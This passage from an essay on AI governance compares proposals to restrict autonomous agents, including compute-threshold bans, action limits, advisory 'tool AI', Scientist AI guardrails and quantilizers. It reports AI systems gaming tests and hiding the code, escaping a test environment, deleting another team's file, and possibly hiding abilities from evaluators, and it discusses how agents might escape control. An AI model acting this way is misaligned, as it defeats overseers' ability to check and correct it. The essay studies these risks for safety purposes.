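The proposed ban applies only above some level of capability. Osogami writes that Cohen and colleagues would count a system as dangerously capable if its developer used enough resources that it might have dangerous capabilities, and that the only specific measure they suggest is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On the podcast, Cohen said regulators would first list the capabilities an agent would need to escape control and take over infrastructure, then estimate the computation and type of training needed to produce them. He suggested a cutoff of "10 to the 20 something" operations, or perhaps "10 to the 30 something", and accepted that the rule would stop some harmless systems.

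For comparison, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of a model's parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. For Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, this gives

6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 4 × 10²⁵

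The model exceeds the threshold, although today's leading agents are far more capable. The Act imposes duties such as technical documentation, which a developer can manage. A ban at the same threshold would have blocked the model.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, so they recommend that regulators use it only as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely. Any precautions that a compute threshold triggers automatically should, in their view, be removable if they turn out to be unnecessary. This doesn't fit easily with the ban, because Cohen and colleagues doubt that the closer examination would work.

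The two positions are easier to reconcile if regulators test what an agent can do rather than what it would choose to do. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses "tripwires" to mean capabilities that could pose catastrophic risks and should therefore trigger strong and possibly costly protections. For example, testers could measure whether an agent can break into a well-defended network without having to learn whether it would do so unprompted. But an agent that recognised the test could hide its ability. Most existing tripwires also come from AI companies that have explained little about how they chose them. One advantage of a limit on compute is that it doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour.

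Training compute also doesn't account for any ability that an agent gains while running, for instance by searching through many possible plans before each action. Osogami considers counting that computation as well and finds four problems. Researchers know less about how much ability it adds, several operators can run the same agent in parallel, one run can reuse the stored results of another, and an agent can train itself to do in one step what once took a long search. For example, a billing agent that kept last month's plan in its notes would still benefit from the search that produced it, but this month's count would not include that search.

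The definition also does not specify how long a "long time horizon" is. Composer 2 learns from rewards that arrive hundreds of tool calls later, but its tasks usually take minutes. Regulators would have to decide whether to count steps, hours or something else, and a developer could respond by dividing one long task into many short ones.

### Drawing the line at autonomy

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, is instead most concerned about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. His essay *Keep the Future Human* distinguishes these from self-driving cars, which are autonomous but narrow, and from chatbots that only answer questions, which are general but not autonomous. In the chapter *How to not build AGI* (2025), he reserves prohibition mainly for runaway development towards superintelligence and would have strong institutions manage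 other powerful general systems. He wants anything prohibited to be defined as precisely as possible, but his three properties all come in degrees, and a user can add autonomy to a chatbot after release with a few hundred lines of harness code. Aguirre looks to computing hardware for something governments can count and audit.

Osogami would limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. Developers first exclude any action that is dangerous by itself. Regulators may then allow sequences of T actions once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. An agent that reaches the limit must either stop or continue under a person's supervision. This rule is appealing because an agent's own software can count its actions, whereas nobody can observe the full state of the world or list every route to a catastrophe. For agents that work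 as a team, the limit would apply to the whole network of their actions, though Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

An agent that is safe at T − 1 may not be safe at T, because a harmful plan that needs 300 innocent-looking actions does no harm at 299. Regulators would also have little evidence to go on. An agent with 50 possible actions has about 10³⁴ possible sequences of length 20, and regulators would have seen only those that earlier agents chose. A more capable agent might choose very different ones. Osogami presents the rule as a baseline for further research and says that slowing the growth of autonomy is intentional.

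Much also depends on what counts as one action, because a single shell command can start a script that performs thousands of operations. Osogami argues that an agent is not ready for deployment if developers can't ensure the safety of each individual action. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude any coding agent with an unrestricted shell.

The three proposals come apart when applied to some imaginary systems:

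| System | Cohen and colleagues | Aguirre | Osogami |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very capable general agent, scored on a company's results over ten years | Ban | Has the full combination | Limit on consecutive actions |
| Close imitation of a human engineer, working alone for months | Exempt | May have the full combination | Limit on consecutive actions |
| Autonomous planner for delivery routes and nothing else | Ban only if it could escape control | Too narrow | Limit on consecutive actions |
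| Very capable system that writes ten-year plans and takes no action | Ban | Not autonomous | No actions to limit |

Cohen would exempt the system that imitates a person because it would act about as competently as that person, however much it understands internally. He concedes that someone might retrain such a system to use its hidden abilities for another purpose. Whether to exempt the adviser in the last row depends on whether the danger comes from acting or from searching for the best long-term plan.

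### Tool AI and Armstrong's objection

Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the danger comes from AI systems acting on their own calculations. He raised the idea of "tool AI" in a 2011 exchange with the investor Jaan Tallinn and developed it the following year in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. In his account, a tool and an agent may both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but the agent carries out the action, while the tool displays it with its likely results and some alternatives. Google Maps, for example, finds a fast route that the driver is free to ignore.

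Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* challenges the idea that a system is safe if it only recommends plans and leaves people to carry them out. Suppose someone asks a powerful tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be more capable than anyone on the staff. For almost any goal, then, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan need not say so openly. It might have that effect as a by-product of something complicated, or it might lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

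The argument requires only that the tool rank plans by how well they achieve the goal, and that it consider plans involving its own software. "Want" in the title is misleading because the tool doesn't need to desire anything. One reader replied that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would have no reason to create an agent that carries on. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still be to build an agent. Another reader asked how to keep people from making a tool more agent-like when each small addition seems like a good idea, which can happen without a scheming plan.

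Armstrong's objection is weak against Google Maps, which considers only routes. It is strongest against a general planner whose users can't follow its reasoning, and Armstrong left open how far the simple version applies to real systems. If he is right about such planners, Cohen and colleagues have good reason to include them in the ban even when they take no action.

Cohen's proposed adviser, "Boxed Myopic AI", is still a reinforcement learning agent. A person talks with the agent in a sealed room, and the episode ends when the person presses a button to open the door. The agent may understand the outside world, but nothing that happens there can affect its reward. Cohen admits that the system would be inconvenient for some uses because it couldn't deal with the economy at high speed. If the person in the room sets the reward, the agent could also still gain by telling them whatever sounds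 best.

### Predicting instead of planning

"Scientist AI" drops the search for plans as well. Bengio, Cohen and others proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and Bengio now develops it at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal. LawZero presented a formal safety case in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio, Richardson, Cohen and others, gives the mathematics.

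Bengio and colleagues trace unplanned agency to two features of current training. Models that learn to imitate human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and reinforcement learning then rewards outputs for their effects on evaluators. They are therefore warier of imitation than Cohen was on the podcast. Their predictor has a single job, which is to estimate the probability that a statement y is true, given a context x and a fixed body of data D:

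Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

Q is the predictor's estimate. P is the ideal answer, which follows from Bayes' rule and a starting assumption that favours simpler explanations.

Before training, the developers convert the data into a form that separates facts from claims. Only direct measurements, computation results and proven statements count as facts. Everything else becomes a record that somebody said something. For example, a website's assertion that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society said so in 2025. The predictor then has to treat the truth of each claim as an unknown that may help explain why people made it.

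Suppose a new drug has a 20% chance of working, and its manufacturer announces that it works. If the manufacturer would announce this for 95% of drugs that work and 60% of those that don't, the announcement raises the probability only to 28% by Bayes' rule. An independent trial then gives a positive result, which happens for 80% of drugs that work and 5% of those that don't. This raises the probability to 86%. A model that imitates text would continue the manufacturer's press release by praising the drug, whereas the predictor should give the probability that the drug works.

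For harder questions, a second component called the explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch. The predictor estimates the probability of each, and the system averages the results over several sets of statements. People can read the statements to see what the answer is based on.

The main rule is that nothing in training may depend on what happens after people use the predictor's answers. Developers may train the predictor to forecast the effects of an answer, but they may not reward it for causing good effects or pick the version whose answers worked out best in use. They may add the observed effects to a later predictor's training data as ordinary records. Cursor's training of Composer on customers' reactions would break this rule.

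In 2026 Bengio told the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours that the approach requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data. It could still be expensive, because the safety case depends on training a new model instead of adapting a language model. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, puts LawZero's funding at about $35 million.

### The scaffold, the guardrail and tools

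The predictor outputs only probabilities. Ordinary code around it, called the scaffold, decides which questions to put to it and what to do with the answers. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor as a guardrail. It compares the probability of some harm H, which people define in advance, with and without the release:

Δ = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold)

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)), also known as the log-odds. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the scaffold withholds the answer. With α = 0.1, an answer that raised the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2% would give Δ ≈ 0.69, and the scaffold would block it. An answer that raised it to only 0.105% would give Δ ≈ 0.05 and pass.

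Small increases can accumulate. If a hundred such answers each added the same amount to the log-odds of harm, its probability would rise from 0.1% to about 12%, even though every answer had passed. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and require separate evidence that the total risk stays within a limit. They also assume that withholding an answer is safe, which might not be true in a medical emergency.

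An answer can also change the thing it predicts. A forecast that a bank will fail, for example, may start a run that makes it fail. The scaffold therefore searches for a forecast that the predictor would still give after taking into account the effect of publishing it. More than one forecast may qualify, as when the bank would probably survive if the published chance of failure were 5% but probably fail if it were 90%. The scaffold then chooses between them by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as taking the safer forecast.

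The scaffold may query a database, run a simulation or execute code, but only if this reduces the error in the answer to the current question. The result enters the predictor only as added context, and any new document must first go through the same conversion as the training data. If a trained component selects the tool calls, its developers should define success as better prediction, not as some effect on the world. The billing system could therefore read logs and run tests on a copy of the code before estimating whether a repair would work. The safety case would not cover a predictor trained on feedback from its own interventions.

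### What the theorem proves

Even with an honest objective, training might by chance produce a predictor that underestimates harm in just the way needed to let a disaster through. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit. They sort all possible predictors into bands with nearly equal training loss, which measures how far a predictor is from the ideal answers. Their main theorem then states that, at every stage of training,

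probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band among randomly initialised networks. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes a few lines. Training can raise the dangerous share of each band to at most C · R, so the average over bands is also at most C · R. Showing that R and C are small is harder, and the paper gives arguments for this but no proof.

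The argument about R is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and harm requires it to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. According to the paper, this number is only illustrative and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so small almost entirely because the example assumes independence. A neural network uses the same weights for every message, so one blind spot, such as a failure to recognise gradual manipulation, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If 1% of predictors had that blind spot, the share making all 10,000 mistakes would be 1%.

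The argument about C is that training contains no signal about the consequences of using the predictor, so nothing in it directly favours dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if they shared some feature that it rewards. Neither C nor R can be calculated in practice. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors within a band, and finding many would disprove a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

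The paper also gives a simpler result that doesn't involve C or R. As computation increases, the predictor approaches the ideal answers, so if a system guarded by the ideal answers is safe, the real system becomes safe in the limit. Developers never reach that limit, and the theorem about C and R is meant to cover the stages before it.

A predictor might also know things that it can't or doesn't express. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts that it may withhold knowledge but argues that it won't lie, so people can trust it when it is highly confident. ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true. The 2026 paper offers only a partial solution, in which harmful answers would have to either pass through statements that people can inspect or produce a pattern of errors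 that training penalises. Its safety case doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or groups of interacting predictors.

### Turning the predictor back into an agent

A short program could turn the predictor back into an agent. It would list possible actions, query the predictor for the probability that each one achieves some goal, carry out the most promising one, and repeat. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees don't prevent this. According to Wiblin, LawZero intends Scientist AI to guard other systems in the near term and to act as an agent in the longer term. Other developers would have a commercial motive to build agents if Gwern Branwen is right that agents outperform tools.

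Such an agent would have some advantages over one trained by reinforcement learning. Its goal would be written in code that people can read, and the guardrail could block individual actions. But a search through many plans is likely to find some that the predictor misjudges. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in a thousand. A person who asks about one harmful plan will probably get a warning, but a program that examines 10,000 of them will find about ten that pass. If harmful plans also tend to achieve the goal fastest, the program may well choose one of those ten.

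The paper's accuracy results do not rule this out. They show that confident errors become rare among the questions that arise in use, assuming the predictor's answers to those questions approach the ideal ones. A program that searches for favourable answers changes which questions arise and will tend to select the rare errors. The authors leave the safety of agents built on the predictor to future work. If such an agent were capable enough and pursued a long-term goal, it would also fall under the ban Cohen and colleagues propose, however its predictor was trained.

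### Advice that nobody checks

An adviser that only produces text can still cause harm if people do whatever it recommends. Osogami mentions a legal team that submitted a court filing citing cases ChatGPT had invented, and a professor who tried to fail students because ChatGPT wrongly claimed to have written their papers.

Scientist AI should help with errors like these, because an honest predictor would give an invented case a low probability. Users would still need to check its advice, since someone who follows a thousand recommendations, each correctly rated 99% likely to work, should expect about ten to fail. Those failures would usually be scattered. An adviser trained to win its users' approval is more worrying, because its mistakes could all favour whatever people accept most readily.

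Careful review also takes time. An engineer who approved 20 repairs a day, each of the median size in Cursor's benchmark, would have to read more than 3,600 lines. Reading only the repairs that the guardrail rated as risky would save time, but if the predictor underestimated some danger, the engineer would also not read the most dangerous repairs.

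## The case against holding agents back

The best-known argument against tool AI, Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, begins with the time it takes to check an adviser's work. The essay predates today's language-model agents and responds to the hope that systems that only inform people could bring the benefits of superintelligence without the risk. Branwen accepts that agents can do harm, but argues that people will choose them anyway because they are worth more and because acting makes them more intelligent.

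### A person in the loop sets the speed limit

Suppose the billing agent takes 30 minutes to prepare a repair and an engineer takes 30 minutes to approve it, so the whole job takes an hour. If a new agent works ten times faster, the job takes 3 + 30 = 33 minutes, which is only 1.8 times faster than before. Even an infinitely fast agent would no more than double the speed. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction f of a job becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

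1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. However large s gets, the result can't exceed 1/(1 − f).

Removing the engineer speeds up the job by a larger factor as the agent improves. With the original agent, dropping the approval would cut the job from 60 minutes to 30. With the faster one, it would cut the job from 33 minutes to 3, making it eleven times faster. At that point, Branwen argues, a company may well prefer an unsupervised agent even if it is worse in other respects. The extreme case is high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell in fractions of a second and no firm could stay profitable with many people in the process.

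This calculation follows one job from start to finish. A company with many unrelated bugs could let the agent start on the next repair while an engineer reads the last one, and could hire more engineers. Ten engineers could approve 20 repairs an hour, as many as the faster agent can produce, so review would add to the wage bill without slowing output. Neither change helps when each step depends on the last, as when each fix to a program reveals the next fault. The company could also review only one repair in five. The average job would then take 3 + 6 = 9 minutes, 6.7 times faster than at the start, but four repairs in five would go live unread.

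Branwen also doubts that human overseers add much once the machine is good enough. In "advanced chess", people compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players let the programs do most of the playing and chose among their suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, some as small as a misclick, increasingly decided games, and people now mainly prepare the openings. Overseers who seldom intervene also lose the skill to do so, like drivers who follow satellite navigation. But chess is an unusually favourable case, because a chess program is built to win, which is exactly what its user wants. Human checks could still be valuable when an agent's proxy reward differs from what people want, even if they add nothing in chess.

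Finally, customers want results more than advice. Branwen cites YouTube, which switched from a system that predicted the next video to a reinforcement learning system that also considered the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called this the site's largest single launch improvement in two years and said that it could "lead the users toward a different state". This is good evidence that accounting for later effects can be profitable. It also gave the system an incentive to change people, a small example of what advocates of advisory systems fear.

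### Acting as a way of learning

The essay also argues that a system can learn more from less data if it chooses its actions well, and this would apply even if nobody minded waiting for approval. Branwen uses "action" broadly, to include a network's choices about which part of its input to examine, how long to keep computing, which examples to train on and which experiment to run.

Suppose an engineer wants to know the temperature at which a component fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If the tests are evenly spaced and chosen in advance, the engineer needs about 1,000. A program that picks each test after seeing the previous result can halve the remaining range every time, so it needs only 10 tests, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If ε is the permitted error as a fraction of the range, the number of tests falls from about 1/ε to about log₂(1/ε).

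Fixed data also have gaps. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their work seldom show what happens after one. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then played against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman level and exposed it to positions missing from the human records. Branwen concludes that a tool may be unsafe because it makes poor decisions outside routine use.

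But most of these actions give a system no power over the outside world. A system can choose its next training example without access to a live billing system, and AlphaGo explored on a simulated board. A developer could train a system in a simulator and then release it only as an adviser. Scientist AI, for example, can run simulations and query databases. So the argument is stronger against systems that learn only from fixed data than against advisers in general.

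The case against holding agents back is most persuasive where no simulator is good enough and a system has to learn by experimenting with real customers, patients or markets. People could run the experiments for it, but only at human speed. Training an adviser by reward in a simulator also wouldn't satisfy Bengio, who sees that kind of training as a source of unwanted goals.

Language models have since provided evidence for both sides. They gained broad knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, without acting in the world. More recently, reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. It is harder to apply to tasks where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction.

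### The superset proof

Branwen offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match or exceed a tool. An agent can decide to do nothing except communicate, in which case it is a tool. Where acting doesn't help, it can therefore do as well as the tool, and where acting does help, it can do better. In symbols, if V(π) is the true value of a policy π, then

max V(π) over agent policies ≥ max V(π) over tool policies

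because the first set contains the second.

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best policy in each set, and a developer gets whichever policy training finds. Suppose the best tool policy is worth 0.7, and letting the system act adds two policies, an excellent one worth 0.9 and a reward hack worth −1. If the proxy reward scores the hack highest, training that maximises the proxy will select it. The value of the released policy then falls from 0.7 to −1, even though the best available policy has improved from 0.7 to 0.9.

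Branwen also assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a horizon long enough for exploration to be worthwhile. Learning when to stop can require great reliability. If acting adds one unit of value in half of 1,000 jobs and destroys 50 units in each of the others, an agent that always acts when it should gains 500 units. Ten harmful actions would wipe out that gain, so to come out ahead the agent must hold back in more than 98% of the jobs where acting would do harm. The agent in Gray Swan's tests that deleted another team's file to free up space acted when it should have held back.

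The second assumption conflicts with the proposed limit on an agent's horizon. An agent with a short horizon may never find exploration worthwhile, so the proof does not guarantee that it will beat a tool. Branwen concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train, but expects them to win in the long run as datasets and computers grow.

The proof also covers only performance. It leaves out the assurance that comes from a tool having no key to the live system, which matters because an agent with a key might start using it in a new situation.

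### Google DeepMind's judgement on weaker optimisation

Developers can also leave an agent's abilities intact and make it optimise less hard. Google DeepMind's April 2025 safety plan, by Shah and colleagues, discusses satisficers and quantilizers, which might prevent reward hacking even when nobody can detect it in training. But Shah and colleagues expect such limits to reduce performance significantly, because they restrict an agent's planning and execution uniformly, and they don't expect the benefit to be worth the loss.

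Limiting an agent can make it much less useful on long tasks. Suppose a job has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and the best action at each step works 99.9% of the time. An agent that always takes the best action finishes the job 95% of the time. If a limit makes it pick at random among several good actions that work 99% of the time on average, it finishes only 61% of the time, because the limit makes every step less reliable, including the many where the agent had no opportunity to hack its reward.

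Shah and colleagues don't measure the loss, though. They write that researchers have not tested most of the limits they discuss in the most advanced systems, and that the trade-off needs more experiments. Their verdict is an informed expectation from DeepMind, which builds such systems. It doesn't contradict Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks' Law, which concerns whether a weaker optimiser can be better than no agent. Shah and colleagues are comparing a weaker optimiser with other ways to make a strong agent safe.

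The paper proposes relying mainly on "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people judge an agent's work so that training can penalise bad behaviour. It also favours a more selective limit that combines a short training horizon with approval feedback. A trusted overseer rewards each part of a plan for looking sensible, and later results don't affect the reward. For example, a coding agent that writes its own tests might choose ones that are easy to cheat on. Such tests don't look very useful, so the overseer would reward them less than tests that cover the problem well, even without noticing the trick.

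DeepMind therefore accepts some limits on agents, but objects to losing usefulness at every step when a narrower limit might stop the same hack. The narrower limit depends on the overseer's judgement, however, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a very powerful agent could still exploit approval feedback. Uniformly weaker optimisation was supposed to help when that judgement fails.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on effectiveness and drive

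Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known proponents of the view that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, also doubt that developers can keep a capable AI as a tool. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven and more like agents, whatever anyone calls them. Their argument doesn't depend on customers' preferences.

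Yudkowsky and Soares start from the claim that developers grow AIs instead of crafting them. A developer rewards success and gets whatever habits produced it. Anthropic did not ask its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model to cheat, but reported that it sometimes passed tests by returning the expected values directly or by changing the tests. Users said it also hid such code in other files. OpenAI's o1 escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. Yudkowsky and Soares expect more of this behavior as developers train AIs on harder problems, since longer tasks require more initiative. They add that the companies are trying to build agents anyway, because users and investors want them.

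If they are right, a developer can't easily keep an agent's usefulness without its drive. An agent that can finish a month's work must get round obstacles that nobody foresaw, and it may treat a badly written permission as another one. The o3 experiments, in which training increased attention to the grader, are consistent with this. But individual incidents don't establish a general law, and Gray Swan's results show that some very capable agents cheat less than weaker ones. Behaviour also depends heavily on what training rewards. Cursor's Composer, for example, became more hesitant when its reward made inaction safe. The argument applies less to a system like Scientist AI, whose developers wouldn't reward it for getting things done.

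Branwen thus agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that developers are unlikely to stick to building tools. But Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should stop the development of superintelligence altogether, not that developers should build unrestricted agents. They think nobody knows how to make a superintelligent agent safe, and that calling it a tool won't help.

### What autonomy is worth now

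When Branwen wrote the essay, the value of general-purpose agents was largely a prediction. The Remote Labor Index now measures it directly, by giving AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do and counting how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded in 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

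A simple calculation shows why the rise matters commercially. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, an agent's attempt costs $20, and checking the result costs the client $50. A client who tries the agent first pays $70 and then hires the freelancer if the attempt fails. The average cost is

$70 + (1 − p) · $600

where p is the agent's success rate. At 2.5% this comes to $655, so trying the agent wastes money. At 41.3% it comes to about $422, a saving of 30%. Someone still has to check every result, because the client doesn't know in advance which projects will be among the 58.7% that fall short.

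METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures autonomy by the difficulty of the tasks an agent can finish. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR has people and agents attempt the same tasks, then fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time people take. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

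The 27 hours describe how long a person would need, not how long an agent can safely run alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human time is also closer to what a new hire or contractor would need than to what someone who already knows the project would need. Even with a 50% success rate, a second attempt may not fix a failure. On tasks near the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

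Outside analysts broadly confirm the growth in time horizons but not their exact lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for the AIs barely increased between tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

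A larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble ordinary work. METR's standard tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's newer tests include some work that calls for judgement, such as designing new evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The commercial case for autonomy is therefore strongest for work with a clear test of success, and much less certain for other work.

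None of these figures measures what would be lost by using an advisory system instead. Neither the Remote Labor Index nor METR's tests include people working with an equally capable adviser. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% reflects newer models' better knowledge and reasoning as well as their better ability to act alone, and much of that improvement would make an adviser better too. If a task takes a person 27 hours alone and 5 hours with good advice, a successful agent saves 5 hours compared with the adviser, not 27. A proper estimate of how much usefulness is lost by restricting agents would compare agents and advisers on the same tasks and include the time people spend checking the agent's work.

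### Accidents, and work that doesn't need full autonomy

Any estimate of an agent's value also has to subtract the damage it does. Shah and colleagues point out that safety is part of performance, since nobody wants an unsafe agent. Branwen mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012, as an example of how hard it is for people to step in before losses mount. The software's speed made human approval of each trade impractical, and it also let the losses grow so large.

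The billing agent shows when removing oversight can be worthwhile. Working alone, the faster version completes 20 repairs an hour. Suppose 10% of them are faulty, so it produces 18 good repairs and 2 bad ones. With an engineer approving each repair, it completes about 1.8 an hour, and suppose only 2% of those are faulty. Removing the engineer therefore adds about 16 good repairs and 2 bad ones an hour. That is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad repair is less than roughly eight times the benefit of a good one. A misprinted invoice might meet that condition, but charging every customer twice would not. A company making this calculation will also tend to count only the losses it has to pay for, and nobody has a reliable probability for the disasters that worry Cohen and colleagues.

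Many tasks also gain little from full autonomy. Shah and colleagues suggest "bounded autonomy", in which a person issues commands and an agent carries out well-defined tasks with fixed resources. They argue that this gives up little value, because goals such as curing diseases require deep expertise but rarely full autonomy. Amdahl's law supports their argument. If a clinical trial takes two years and human approval adds a week, removing the approval saves about 1% of the total time. The speed argument for autonomy is strong only where human decisions take up a large share of the time, as in trading and quick software repairs.

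Agents can also be given levels of autonomy between giving advice and acting without limits. A trading program can act in microseconds but buy only from a fixed list and stop when its losses reach a set maximum. Shah and colleagues cite self-driving cars as combining a high degree of automation with human control, since the passenger chooses the destination and can tell the car to stop. They expect resistance when such arrangements burden users with information and decisions, and they note that users may want fewer interruptions as agents become more reliable. A stop command also helps only if the user sees the danger in time, which is harder with a software agent that can make thousands of changes before anyone looks.

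## How useful an agent remains when it optimises less

How much usefulness an agent loses when it optimises less depends on how the developer weakens its optimisation. Shah and colleagues expect the loss to outweigh the benefit, but neither their paper nor Goldilocks' Law quantifies it. Researchers have specified several designs precisely enough to calculate what each one guarantees and gives up, and have tested some of them on games and language models.

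### Satisficers and quantilizers

A satisficer stops at the first option that is good enough, so the billing agent might accept any repair that passes 95% of the tests. It has no reason to make the remaining tests pass, but nothing restricts how it reaches the threshold, and deleting some of the failing tests would work. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, also mentions the objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser, because a maximiser is very good at reaching thresholds.

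*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models' answers. Its method maximises one main objective and requires the others only to reach acceptable levels. The paper leaves open whether this reduces over-optimisation, and the method still applies full optimisation pressure to the main objective.

Taylor's 2015 alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base policy π₀, such as an imitation of the company's engineers. It ranks the base policy's possible actions by expected score and keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the base policy's probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their probabilities under the base policy. At q = 1, the agent behaves exactly like the base policy. As q approaches 0, the choice narrows to the highest-scoring action that the base policy would ever take.

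An action that survives the cut becomes at most 1/q times likelier than before, and every other action becomes impossible. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a, then

Q(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q

Now let h(a) be the harm an action does, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected harm of the base policy

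The score doesn't appear in this derivation, so the limit holds however badly the designers chose the proxy reward.

Suppose the engineers' habits lead to a disastrous repair, costing $1 million, once in 100,000 attempts. The base policy's expected harm is $10 per repair. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes such a repair at most once in 10,000 attempts, so its expected harm is at most $100 per repair. The harm reaches $100 only if every disastrous repair scores in the top tenth. A maximiser has no such limit and will choose a disastrous repair every time if that repair scores highest.

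The gain in usefulness depends on how much the base policy's actions vary. If their scores follow a bell curve, the average score of a quantilizer rises as follows:

| q | Average score, in standard deviations above the base policy | Expected harm, as a multiple of the base policy's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | At most 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | At most 10 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | At most 100 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | At most 1,000 |

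The first tenfold increase in possible harm adds 1.75 standard deviations of benefit, the second adds 0.9, and the third adds 0.7. A moderate q therefore provides much of the available benefit, at least for a single decision. According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better.

### Twenty decisions in a row

A coding agent makes many decisions, and each one can multiply the limit on harm. Suppose that leaking the customer database takes twenty particular actions, and that the base policy takes each one a tenth of the time when it comes up. The base policy would complete the sequence once in 10²⁰ attempts. But if each of those actions makes up the top-scoring tenth of the base policy's choices, an agent that quantilizes every step separately with q = 0.1 will leak the database every time. The limit is now 10²⁰ times the base policy's harm,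 which is too high to rule out even a certain leak.

If the harm of each action didn't depend on the others, the factor would stay at 10. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions under an assumption of this kind and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so computation isn't the main obstacle. But real accidents often violate the assumption, because they come from combinations of steps that would be harmless alone.

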